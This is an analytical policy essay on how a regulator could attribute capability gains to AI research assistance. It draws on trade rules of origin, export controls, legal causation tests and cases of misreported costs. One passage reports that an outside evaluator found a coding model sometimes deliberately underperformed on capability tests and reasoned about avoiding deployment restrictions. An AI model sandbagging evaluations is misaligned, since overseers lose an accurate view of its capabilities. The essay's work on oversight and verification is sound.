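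A hypothetical $30,000 car has $15,000 of core parts. Those parts contain $3,600 of foreign material, so they are 76 percent North American and qualify. The rest of the car contains another $6,000 of foreign material.

| | American count | Mexican and Canadian count |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign material in the core parts | $3,600 | $0 |
| Other foreign material | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Regional value content | 68% | 80% |
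| Meets the 75 percent rule | No | Yes |

The car passes under one count and fails under the other, even though everyone agrees on the price of every part. Data from the dispute suggest that the Mexican and Canadian method could reduce North American content by 10 to 20 percent per vehicle.

A panel ruled against the United States in December 2022, and nobody can appeal the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Fortnam (2024), in *USTR sticks to USMCA auto rules interpretation despite panel verdict*, reported that the United States had made clear it did not intend to comply. The governments still had no agreement in July 2026, when the United States also declined to renew the USMCA in its current form. The treaty remains in force with annual reviews. ICPA, a trade compliance association, reported in its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Rules of Origin* (2026) that it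 had found no legally effective change to the origin rules by October 18, and that the next round of talks between the United States and Mexico had no announced date as of November 8.

A rule on AI's share would need an answer to the same question. If people did most of the work on a contractor's dataset and AI did the rest, does the whole dataset count as human work? The treaty left room for a dispute even over physical parts with known prices, and AI research has many more layers of inputs.

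### Small shares and direct products

American export controls offer two more ways to decide when a contribution matters. The US government restricts exports of sensitive goods and technology, and claims authority over some foreign products made with them. Under its de minimis rule, a foreign product generally comes under US control if controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran. For a few sensitive items, the limit is zero. A German machine that sells for $1 million and contains $200,000 of controlled American parts would be exempt for most destinations but not for Iran.

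The foreign-direct-product rule can apply to a product with no American parts, such as a chip made in a Taiwanese factory that uses American software and machines. In 2020 the United States used the rule to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from such chips. Officials don't have to calculate what share of the chip is American. To keep the rule from covering a vast number of ordinary goods, the government specifies which technologies, products, destinations and buyers it applies to, and limits it to the immediate product of the technology or of a plant that the technology made possible.

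### A model with 5 percent AI content

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a new model: $40 million on chips, $30 million on outside data and software, $25 million on staff and $5 million on running AI research agents. The agents find a better training method. The model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor, but without the agents it would have scored 10 points higher.

Under the value-content formula, the model counts as 95 percent human and 5 percent AI. A rule capping AI's share of the cost at 10 percent would allow it, even though removing the agents would halve the gain. The export-control limit of 25 percent would also allow it.

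As in growth accounting, a cost share can be a reasonable guide to the effect of spending slightly more on agents, but it is a poor guide to the effect of having none. The first million dollars may pay for the crucial discovery and the fifth for minor improvements. Similarly, basic chips account for very little of a car's price, but a shortage of them from the manufacturer Nexperia forced several carmakers to cut production in late 2025.

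The low figure for those chips is the right one for a trade ministry, because the 75 percent rule is meant to direct spending to North American factories. A threshold on AI research assistance is about what AI makes possible, which spending measures poorly and can even track in the wrong direction. If running the agents became ten times cheaper, AI's content would fall from 5 to about 0.5 percent even though the agents did the same work.

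The choice of costs matters as much here as it does for the wheel hub. If only staff and agents are counted, AI's share is 5 / 30, or 17 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent limit. Roll-up could also reverse the result. If AI did a fifth of the work on the outside data and software, measured by cost, counting that work adds $6 million and raises AI's content to 11 percent. With a roll-up rule that treats anything at least three quarters human as wholly human, the figure stays at 5 percent.

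The tests without percentages do little better. Training is surely a substantial transformation, since it turns a network of random numbers into a working model. If the credit goes to whoever carries out the training, the model counts as human-made when an engineer starts the run and AI-made when an agent does, regardless of who invented the method. A change-of-classification test would be useless. Code, data and experimental results all become something else when they go into a trained network, so every model would count as human-made.

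The direct-product approach would cover this model. A lawmaker could list certain AI agents and certain kinds of work, such as designing a training method, and apply the rule to any model that results from listed agents doing listed work. An inspector would need to know what the agents did but not how much it mattered. But a trivial change to the training method would count as much as a breakthrough, so a rule with a broad list would come close to banning AI research assistance.

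### What an invoice provides

Rules of origin work as well as they do because each imported part has an invoice with a price that a buyer and a seller agreed on. The list of materials is also closed, since even a car's thousands of parts are all physically in the car, and their costs can be checked against the total.

A developer doesn't buy its own agents' work, so the work has no sale price. Suppose the agents cost $5 million to run, customers would have paid $20 million for the same service, and the project's other costs are $95 million. AI's content is then 5 percent at cost and 17 percent at the market price. Trade law faces a similar problem when one branch of a company sells to another, and the Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020) have separate schedules on unacceptable transaction values and on allocating shared costs. A regulator could write similar conventions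 for pricing an agent's time, but they wouldn't capture the value of its ideas, since a suggestion that transforms the training method may cost no more than a useless one. Free software would also add nothing to AI's content, even if AI had written all of it.

A list of inputs can also become outdated. Under NAFTA, any car part that negotiators had not listed in the early 1990s counted as North American, wherever it came from. As cars gained new technology, more foreign parts qualified automatically, and the USMCA ended the practice. A list of AI research tasks from 2024 could become outdated in the same way within months if every task not on it counted as human work.

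### What an AI rule could borrow

The USMCA has a better default, which is to count materials of undetermined origin as foreign. A rule could likewise count a developer's internal work as AI's unless records show that people did it, which would give the developer a reason to keep good records. This default would be too strict for public software, because AI's part in it is so poorly recorded that a developer might have to count nearly all of it as AI's.

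The records have to be made at the time of the work. Used cars must meet the same origin rules as new ones, but dealers say no records exist that could prove compliance for cars built before the USMCA took effect. A developer that began logging its agents' work only after a rule took effect would have the same trouble with its older code. US customs now issues identifiers for approved carmakers' certifications, and importers enter them when they claim the lower duty. A regulator could similarly require an identifier that links each new model to the logs of the research behind it.

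Trade law's allowance for small shares is also useful. Under the USMCA, a product can usually still qualify if the foreign materials that fail the classification test together make up no more than 10 percent of its value. An AI rule with a similar allowance should also add small contributions together, because otherwise a developer could adopt many of them and count none.

A process test doesn't use shares. From July 2027, steel will count as North American for carmakers' purchasing requirements only if nearly all the steelmaking, from the first melting to the final coating, takes place in the region. For AI, an equivalent test might require people to choose the research questions and approve every change to the training method. Logs could show whether people did this, but not whether they understood what they approved.

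Under the USMCA's wage rule, at least 40 percent of a passenger car's value must come from work at plants that pay an average of $16 an hour or more. Carmakers can earn up to 10 percentage points of credit toward that share for spending on research and information-technology wages. A minimum share for human wages would be easy to check at an AI company, but it would be a poor measure of who did the research. In the invented budget, people account for 83 percent of spending on staff and agents. Doubling everyone's salary would raise that to 91 percent without changing any of the work.

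Recent American tariffs also offer a way to reduce the effect of errors. Importers of cars that qualify under the USMCA can apply to pay the extra 25 percent duty only on the non-American content. Misclassifying $1,000 of parts then changes the duty by $250, whereas misclassifying a single dollar can change whether a car meets the 75 percent rule. An AI rule could, for example, add a day to a waiting period for each percentage point of AI's share, so a dispute over two points would change the wait by two days instead of triggering a halt.

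### What compliance costs

Some importers would rather pay a small duty than comply with rules of origin. After the USMCA's stricter rules took effect, the share of cars from Canada and Mexico, by value, for which importers claimed the preference fell from 99.5 percent in 2019 to 91.8 percent in 2023. The ordinary duty was only 2.5 percent, so meeting the rules or proving compliance probably cost more than that for some models. For parts, the share fell from 73.4 to 62.0 percent. It rose to 70.9 percent in 2025, when parts that didn't qualify faced an extra 25 percent tariff, although a change in how the government processes import records may explain some of the increase.

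Small suppliers have the most trouble complying, because many have no trade specialists and carmakers need paperwork from companies several steps down the supply chain. A trade association told USTR that one parts maker had to hire more administrative staff to handle an estimated 25 percent increase in compliance issues. An AI rule that traced contributions through outside suppliers would put a similar burden on small software companies and volunteers.

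Between 2021 and 2025, US customs checked 961 claims for car parts and used vehicles and found problems with 230 of them, or 24 percent. The problems included too little regional content, missing documents and failure to reply, so the figure doesn't measure how many importers cheated, for instance by relabelling foreign goods. It also doesn't measure how common problems are among all imports unless officials chose the claims at random. The goods they checked were worth $90.2 million, about 0.1 percent of the value of the parts for which importers claimed the preference in 2025 alone.

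Carmakers did better than parts suppliers. US officials completed four audits of steel and aluminium in 2024 and two of wages in 2025, and found in all six that the companies had met the requirements. Leading AI developers are more like carmakers than parts suppliers, since there are few of them and they can afford compliance staff. But an auditor can check a carmaker's figures against its suppliers' invoices, while almost all the evidence of what AI agents did inside a developer comes from the developer's own logs.

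## What legal tests of causation would require

A court can hold one person liable for an event that had several causes, whereas customs officers have to give every product a single origin. Judges use different tests to decide which causes count, and the choice of test could determine whether a developer has crossed a threshold on gains "attributable" to AI. In the harmonic-mean example used here, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress from 1 to 1.5 and a larger cluster of chips alone would have raised it to 1.33, but the two together raised it to 2.4. The threshold is a doubling of the old pace.

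### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. A leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge that also included oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it, so the Court reversed the conviction.

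A but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause. The Court gave the example of a baseball team that wins 1–0 because its first batter hits a home run. The win results from the home run even though it also took skilful pitching. If the team had won 5–2, the home run would not have been a but-for cause, because the team would have won without it.

Without AI, the developer's pace would have been 1.33, so it would not have doubled. AI is therefore a but-for cause of the threshold being crossed, and so is the cluster. The developer could not avoid responsibility by pointing to its new chips, because an event can have more than one but-for cause.

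The regulator would need to know only that the developer's pace without AI would have been below 2, so estimates of 1.2 and 1.7 would lead to the same finding. This makes the but-for test easier to apply than a limit on the size of AI's contribution. But the regulator would need better evidence than the prosecution had in Burrage's case, where one expert said that death would have been much less likely without the heroin.

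### When either cause would have been enough

If the threshold were 1.3 times the old pace instead of 2, either AI or the cluster alone would have been enough to cross it, so neither would be a but-for cause. The developer would therefore be exempt under the lower threshold but not the higher one, even though its pace is 2.4 times the old pace in both cases. A developer could deliberately gain this exemption by buying enough chips to pass the threshold without AI.

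Criminal courts face the same problem when two attackers independently inflict fatal wounds at the same moment. They generally hold both liable, although the victim would still have died if only one of them had attacked. The Court acknowledged this exception in Burrage's case but did not rule on it, because no expert thought the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that the American law professor Richard Wright proposed a more general test in 1985. Wright defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). At the threshold of 1.3, one sufficient set consists of AI, the old cluster and the existing staff and data. This set gives a pace of 1.5, but without AI the pace is 1, so AI is a cause. The new cluster is also a cause, because it belongs to a different sufficient set that doesn't include AI. At the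 threshold of 2, every sufficient set has to include both AI and the new cluster, so the NESS test gives the same answer as the but-for test.

*Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) argues that the but-for test works only when there are no surplus causes of this kind. The NESS test is well established among scholars, and *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) adds that courts increasingly accept it once they know about it. But it can require more evidence. At the threshold of 1.3, a regulator would have to estimate how fast the developer would have progressed with AI on its old cluster. The developer could test this by giving some teams AI but only their old allotment of chips.

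The NESS test can also count small contributions as causes. In a standard example, three people lean on a car at the same time and push it off a cliff, and each is a cause even though any two would have been enough. Likewise, if AI, new chips and better data all helped, and any two were enough to double the pace, all three would be causes. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, limits this by excusing contributors whose part "pales by comparison" with the others.

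Wright and Puppe separate causing a harm from being legally responsible for it. A defendant can often avoid responsibility if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway for reasons that were nobody's fault. That defence doesn't fit the two attackers, because both did something wrong, but a threshold on AI research assistance doesn't forbid buying chips. The developer could therefore admit that AI was a cause and argue that its lawful chip purchase would have taken it past 1.3 anyway. This defence is reasonable if the threshold is meant to limit the pace of progress, but poor if it is meant to detect a feedback loop, because AI that can speed up research by half is equally worrying whatever chips the developer has bought.

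### How much is substantial

Some courts ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in the result, which is close to Anthropic's "substantially attributable". In the example, AI would almost certainly count as a substantial factor, since its share of the gain is 36 or 76 percent, depending on the order of the calculation. If its share were 5 percent, the court's decision would be hard to predict.

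The prosecution proposed a similar test in Burrage's case but couldn't say how important a cause had to be. The Court asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50, 15 or 5 percent more likely. It also noted that state courts disagree about contributions that made no difference to the outcome.

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, used "substantial factor" for 75 years before dropping it from the main tests in the latest edition. Wright and Puppe think the phrase confused the factual question of what caused a harm with the policy question of who should be held responsible for it. "Substantially attributable" has the same weakness because it combines an estimate of AI's contribution with a judgment about how much is too much. A rule could separate the two by setting a percentage, but it would then need a way to divide the gain.

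### Dividing responsibility among many contributors

In the US Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the defendant had possessed two images of a child's sexual abuse that thousands of others had also viewed. The victim sought her full losses from him, almost $3.4 million. Nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without him, so under the but-for test he would have owed nothing. The Court found that unacceptable, but also thought it wrong to make one man pay for the acts of thousands. It told trial courts to set an amount that reflected his "relative role", based on factors such as the number of offenders and whether he had distributed the images.

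Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that any such amount would be arbitrary. Trial courts that awarded this victim less than her full losses had given her amounts from $50 to $530,000. Her lawyers estimated that an equal share for each of 71,000 offenders would be $47.

A regulator could also estimate AI's relative role, and one possible estimate is the Shapley value of 56 percent. But a rough estimate is safer for setting a payment than for applying a threshold. Estimating relative roles is better suited to published research, where many companies' AI-assisted work speeds up the whole field and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. A government could use the estimates to divide the cost of safety testing among those companies.

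Under market-share liability, plaintiffs who can't find out which company made the product that injured them can recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about women who developed cancer after their mothers took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. The rule works because sales are a fair guide to how many of the injuries each company caused, but the shares of a developer's budget spent on AI and chips are not a fair guide to how much of a capability gain each caused.

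### Valuing one feature of a product

Patent courts often have to value one part of a complex product, such as a single invention in a smartphone. In *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), which concerned an improved mop head, the US Supreme Court required the patent owner to separate the value of the patented feature from the value of the rest. In 2009, a federal appeals court threw out an award of about $358 million against Microsoft, partly because the patented date-picking tool was a tiny part of Outlook. Two years later, the same court rejected a rule of thumb that gave patent owners 25 percent of the expected profit, because the figure had no connection to the facts of a particular case. A rule that attributed a fixed share of every gain to AI would also ignore the facts of each case.

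In patent cases, experts may look at licence fees for similar inventions, ask customers what they would pay for the feature, or compare the product with the best alternative that doesn't use the patent. The last method is the most useful for AI, because the other two need a market for the feature, and AI's work inside a developer has none. If the developer's best alternative was to increase its staff by half, AI's contribution to the pace falls from 1.07 to 0.69. Patent damages are often based on the royalty the two sides would have agreed on, and that price doesn't measure how much the feature caused.

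### Doubled risk and doubled progress

People who sue over toxic substances usually have to show that the substance more likely than not caused their illness. Doctors often can't tell from examining a patient, so courts look at the relative risk (*RR*), which is the rate of the disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people fall ill, compared with 30 in every 10,000 exposed people. The relative risk is 3, and 20 of the 30 cases are extra. In general, if the unexposed rate is 1, the exposed rate is *RR* and the extra cases are *RR* − 1. As a share of all cases among exposed people, this is

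attributable fraction = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

When the relative risk is 2, the attributable fraction is one half. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for American judges, explain that some courts therefore accept a relative risk above 2 as enough evidence for a jury to find that a substance caused a particular person's illness. Some courts require a relative risk above 2, as a federal court in California did in a 2004 case about breast implants, according to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025). Much of the chapter carried over into the manual's new edition, published in December 2025, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026).

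The same formula works for the progress multiplier *m*, the pace with AI divided by the pace without it:

AI's fraction of current progress = (*m* − 1) / *m*.

At a multiplier of 2, half of the developer's current progress depends on AI, which is a reason to set the threshold there. In the example, *m* is 2.4 / 1.33 = 1.8, so AI accounts for 44 percent of the current pace, even though the pace has more than doubled. With the same inputs and equal weights, this fraction stays between 40 and 50 percent whatever the elasticity of substitution.

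The comparison with disease is limited because every leading developer uses AI, so none can serve as the unexposed group. Green and colleagues also warn against using the relative risk of one cause when another interacts with it, as asbestos does with smoking. For example, a trial on the developer's old cluster would put AI's fraction at 33 percent instead of 44.

### Causes that bring results forward

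In 1988, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that the attributable fraction need not equal the probability that an exposure caused someone's illness. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual formulas can't account for people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so earlier because of the exposure.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 workers exposed to a chemical fall ill within ten years, compared with 20 of 1,000 unexposed workers. The relative risk is 1.5 and the attributable fraction is 33 percent. But the chemical may also have brought forward the other 20 illnesses by several years without changing the ten-year totals. In that case it contributed to all 30, and the probability that it contributed to any one exposed worker's illness is 100 percent.

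Courts count an exposure as a cause if the illness would otherwise have come later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, the attributable fraction is only a lower limit on the probability of causation. A valid relative risk above 2 therefore supports a finding of causation, but one below 2 doesn't rule it out. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) called confusing the attributable fraction with the probability of causation one of the most common errors among experts, and noted that the error appeared in court precedents and legislation.

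This objection matters even more for AI research assistance, because much of AI's effect is to produce results sooner. Suppose a developer makes 18 improvements in a year and would have made 10 without AI, which is again a ratio of 1.8. The formula puts AI's fraction at 44 percent. But if AI also helped staff finish the other 10 improvements sooner, it contributed to all 18. If people would eventually have found all 18 on their own, none of them depended on AI in the long run. The share attributable to AI could therefore be 0, 44 or 100 percent unless the rule specifies a date by which people would have had to make the improvements without AI.

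Courts can allow for timing when they set damages. Green and colleagues note that someone who only hastens back pain that would have come later owes less than someone who causes a lifetime of it. A regulator could similarly count the months that AI saved.

### "Plausible" as a standard of proof

Anthropic's threshold requires only that it be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automation. In American courts, a claimant usually has to prove that a civil claim is more likely than not to be true, and a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Plausibility is the much lower standard that a claimant must meet to keep a judge from dismissing a lawsuit at the start. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court said that a plausible claim must be more than possible but doesn't have to be probable.

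If Anthropic's word means something similar, a 30 percent chance that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling might be enough. That is a sensible standard for an early warning. But the policy isn't consistent, because Anthropic introduces the same condition as an acceleration "for reasons that likely relate to" the automation of AI research, and "likely" suggests a chance above 50 percent. One way to reconcile the two is to read the condition as requiring that automation probably played some part and plausibly a large one.

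The clause may also add very little. Anthropic's pace must be double what it would expect without significant AI help. If that estimate accounts for new chips and staff, AI is already responsible for at least half of the progress in any case that passes the test. The developer in the example would fail on its ratio of 1.8 alone. The clause matters more if the estimate is out of date. If Anthropic had ignored the new cluster and used the old pace of 1, the ratio would be 2.4, and only the clause would prevent the effect of the chips from being attributed to AI.

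A standard this low also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for clearing Claude Mythos Preview in April. The interviews with Anthropic's researchers may show that AI probably wasn't responsible for the jump, but they hardly make it implausible that AI was responsible.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is inconclusive. Burrage won because the government had to prove causation and couldn't. A regulator with the same burden would often lose too, since the developer holds most of the evidence.

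The law could instead presume that AI was responsible once the regulator had shown simpler facts, for example that progress had doubled and that AI agents did much of the research. The developer would then have to prove otherwise. Wright and Puppe describe such presumptions as a second-best form of justice, which some courts use when causation may exist but is generally impossible to prove.

A developer might try to rebut the presumption by showing that its new chips would have doubled the pace without AI. Whether it could succeed depends on the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour. If both have equal weight, the developer would need three times its old compute if they were perfect substitutes, and four times if the elasticity were 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of chips would be enough. Economists haven't settled which figure is right, so a developer that had bought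 five times as many chips could lose simply because nobody knows the elasticity. If the regulator had the burden of proof instead, the same uncertainty would let a developer continue even if AI had caused the doubling.

The fairest burden of proof depends on the consequences of finding that AI caused a capability gain. If the developer only has to file a report or wait 14 days, it is reasonable to presume that AI was the cause, because a mistake does the developer little harm. For a large fine or a long halt, the regulator should have to show that AI was more likely than not the cause. In either case, the rule should state what evidence would rebut the claim that AI was the cause, such as a randomised trial of whole research teams.

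Some presumptions cannot be rebutted. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), another DES case, New York's highest court ruled that manufacturers that had sold the drug for use in pregnancy could not escape liability by proving they hadn't made the pills in question. Wright and Puppe explain that allowing this defense would have disrupted the market-share scheme. If a developer likewise were not allowed to show that chips or people had caused a capability gain, the threshold would simply limit the pace of progress, and nobody would need to attribute the gain to AI.

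## Incentives to misreport AI's contribution, and how to check reports

Most of the evidence will come from the developer, whoever has the burden of proof. A developer close to a threshold benefits from crediting a capability gain to its people, chips or data, because a finding that AI caused the gain could lead to a delay. When it sells the same AI to customers, it benefits from crediting the AI. Chan and colleagues note that individual researchers may also understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

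### Two statements about one model

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. OpenAI reported a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, states that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement".

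Both statements can be true, because the High level requires the equivalent of a good mid-career research engineer, and a model can be very useful for debugging without being that good. But they were based on different evidence. For the system card, OpenAI tested the model on two kinds of task, which it did alone. It was about as good as its predecessors at reproducing changes to OpenAI's code, and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Neither test measures how much faster OpenAI's staff worked with the model, although the High level in the company's policy is about help to researchers. The announcement described how the model sped up the staff's work, but gave no figure.

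The model may also distort the results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions testing its capabilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If a model did this on tests of research skill, even an honest company could report too low a score.

A company near a threshold sometimes has reason to report a high figure. In June, Anthropic published figures on Claude's share of its code while it was preparing to go public and urging an industry-wide pause, as Fortune (2026) reported. High figures could help with both. When Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed its own threshold, its policy did not require it to halt. A company would have much less reason to make such a declaration under a rule that halted only the company that crossed.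 If one company's crossing paused the whole field, the leader might overstate AI's contribution to preserve its lead.

### Moving the result without lying

A developer that knows its scores before it settles the method can often choose the outcome. It might drop a benchmark on which the new model did unusually well, with the plausible justification that the benchmark was nearly saturated. It could also choose where to put the break in the trend. For Claude Mythos Preview, the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on this choice. Anthropic published the whole range, but a company that wanted to stay below 2 could have published only the lowest figure.

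The baseline leaves similar room. Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest it has sustained over "at least three model generations" without significant AI help, but does not define a generation. Suppose a company gained 15 index points in its best 18 months, including 8 in one half-year. If only major versions count as generations, the baseline is 10 points a year and the limit is 20. If three minor releases during that half-year count, the baseline is 16 and the limit is 32.

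A developer can get around a per-model limit by splitting a release. If the limit is 10 points and the gain is 18, the developer can release a partly trained version first and report two gains of 9.

A developer can also get under the limit by buying more chips. Suppose labour and compute are perfect substitutes that contribute equally to research without AI, and AI multiplies the developer's research labour by 3.5. Its pace is then 2.25 times what it would be without AI, which exceeds a limit of 2. If the original pace without AI is 1, doubling compute raises the pace to 2.75 with AI and 1.5 without it. The ratio falls to 1.83, so the developer complies even though its research has sped up. This doesn't work if labour and compute are complements, because extra chips then raise the ratio.

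Staff can take credit for an AI's work without meaning to. A researcher might ask an agent for ten ideas, pick one, and present it at a meeting in their own words. Six months later, an interviewer asks where the idea came from. The researcher remembers choosing it, arguing for it and designing the experiment, and may sincerely claim it as their own. A company could also encourage this by asking for a human author on every proposal.

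### How companies behaved under similar rules

China cuts the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for approved high-technology companies, which must spend a minimum share of their sales on research. The minimum was 4 percent for medium-sized companies. A company with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million could save a million yuan in tax by reporting half a million yuan of office costs as research.

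*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) used tax records to look for misreporting. Far more companies than expected reported research spending just above the minimum for a tax cut. Their other administrative costs also dropped at that threshold, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. The paper estimates that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending. The rest was real, so the policy did increase research, but an official who trusted the reports would have overestimated it considerably.

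An AI developer trying to stay under a limit would relabel costs to make AI's contribution look smaller, and this would be easy to do. It could record the bill for running agents as "cloud computing" and file an agent's experiments under the engineer who started them. A regulator couldn't check for this by looking for suspicious clustering of companies near the limit, because that method requires thousands of companies and there are only a handful of leading developers.

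The Chinese study complicates the case for replacing a hard threshold with a gradual response. In its simulations, a threshold worked better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common. One likely reason is that a credit rewards every company for every yuan it relabels, while a threshold mainly rewards relabelling by companies near it. A waiting period that grew with AI's share would reduce the benefit of misreporting each percentage point, but it would give every developer a reason to underreport that share by a few points.

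Forest carbon credits show what can happen when the party that benefits also estimates the counterfactual. A project earns credits for the difference between actual deforestation and the amount forecast without the project, so a higher forecast means more credits to sell. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) checked 26 projects in six countries. For each one, it combined similar unprotected areas into a comparison forest and measured the deforestation there.

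Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For 18 projects with enough published data, West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of an expected 89 million credits, or about 6 percent, represented real reductions. Verra, which certifies many such projects, argued that the comparison areas were poor matches. The gap doesn't prove dishonesty, since the certification rules allowed generous forecasts.

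A developer would benefit from overestimating how fast it would progress without AI. If the true rate is 10 points a year and the developer claims 13, a limit set at double that rate rises from 20 points to 26. The overestimate would be harder to expose than it was with forests, because no leading developer has worked without AI and could serve as a comparison.

### When the company rewrites the threshold

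A company that sets its own threshold can also avoid crossing it by changing the definition. Anthropic's revisions of April and July 2026 both made its threshold harder to cross, and both came at awkward times. The April revision, which ruled out counting researchers' productivity alone, came within about a month of the staff survey that showed a fourfold gain. The July revision, which added the comparison with the company's fastest past pace, came a week before the cut-off date for its August risk report.

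In thezvi, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, since the point of committing in advance is to resist rationalisation under pressure. But he accepts that some loosening must be possible, because companies wouldn't adopt strict rules they could never relax.

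Anthropic can reply that the early thresholds were badly specified. It acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a company could have met both the 2025 and the April 2026 wording without runaway self-improvement. Anthropic also declared a crossing in November under the stricter July wording, which is evidence against a plan to keep moving the threshold.

That is a good defence of the changes, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but a change can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. A law could let developers tighten a threshold at once but make them wait six months to loosen it. It could also require developers to report results under both the old and new wording for a year, which would show whether a revision had kept a developer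 from crossing the threshold.

### What each check can catch

| Check | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of agents' work | People claiming ideas that an agent recorded first | Conversations outside the logged tools |
| Method filed before results | Benchmarks, breakpoints or generations chosen to suit the scores | A baseline inflated from the start |
| Automation metrics | Claims of little AI use that conflict with spending and staff time | How much of the gain AI caused |
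| Outside review | One-sided analysis | Evidence the developer withholds |
| Whistleblower protection | Orders to relabel work or hide records | Honest mistakes about who contributed what |
| Penalties | Nothing directly, but they discourage false records | Wrong estimates made in good faith |

None of these checks deals with the chip purchase, because it involves no deception. The rule itself has to specify how much compute the developer would have had without AI.

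Anthropic plans to keep logs of agents' work. According to thezvi, Anthropic monitored most use of common coding agents in August, but only a small sample of some other internal traffic. It did not monitor some non-coding use, though it logged most of that. The logs of non-coding use matter for attribution because a model may suggest a research idea in an ordinary conversation, long before an agent writes any code.

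To guard against later editing, a developer could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs. This short code reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches the logs if anyone changes them. The regulator can't use it to check whether the logs were complete in the first place.

Filing the method in advance stops a developer from trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable one. But a baseline set in advance can still be wrong, as it was in the forest projects. An outside body should therefore set the baseline, or the developer should file a formula that adjusts it for the chips and staff actually added.

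Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They include compute's share of research spending, the share of compute used to run AI inside the company, how researchers divide their time, and which actions agents may take without human approval. Companies already track compute and spending closely, so these figures are harder to misreport than survey answers. If a developer said that AI contributed almost nothing, but the share of its compute running internal agents had risen from 2 to 20 percent and its researchers spent half their time reviewing agents' work, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

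But the metrics can't settle the dispute. Compute's share of spending also rises when a company trains a larger model. And if AI does everything except choose the research direction, the metrics may show heavy automation even though research has sped up little. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may understate automation because they fear government intervention. They suggest having outsiders corroborate the figures or run the staff surveys, and having companies report the most sensitive data to governments confidentially.

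*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments interview or survey companies' technical staff directly. Governments could use the paper's definition of heavy automation to ask whether losing AI agents would hurt the company's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. Employees would still have to guess, but their employer wouldn't choose the wording or decide which answers to follow up.

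Outside reviewers can rerun the analysis with different benchmarks and baselines, as METR did with Anthropic's scores. Anthropic's rules for formal reviews are fairly strong, because reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, can see nearly everything, and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Trust asks, or if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and significantly redacts the public report. A company that wrongly finds itself below the threshold can therefore avoid the review most likely to expose the mistake. Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum by letting METR review its February report. METR (2026) published one review of the report as first received and another that accounted for expected changes, so later corrections didn't hide the original weaknesses. A law should make reviews routine, or trigger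 them with something the developer can't easily adjust, such as its total research compute.

Employees may know things that reviewers never see. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of policy breaches, promises to protect the people who make them, and shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff. Before July, the policy called for sharing those risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. California's SB 53 adds legal protection, but mainly for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A research engineer whose manager told them to put their own name on an AI agent's idea might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law could still protect them.

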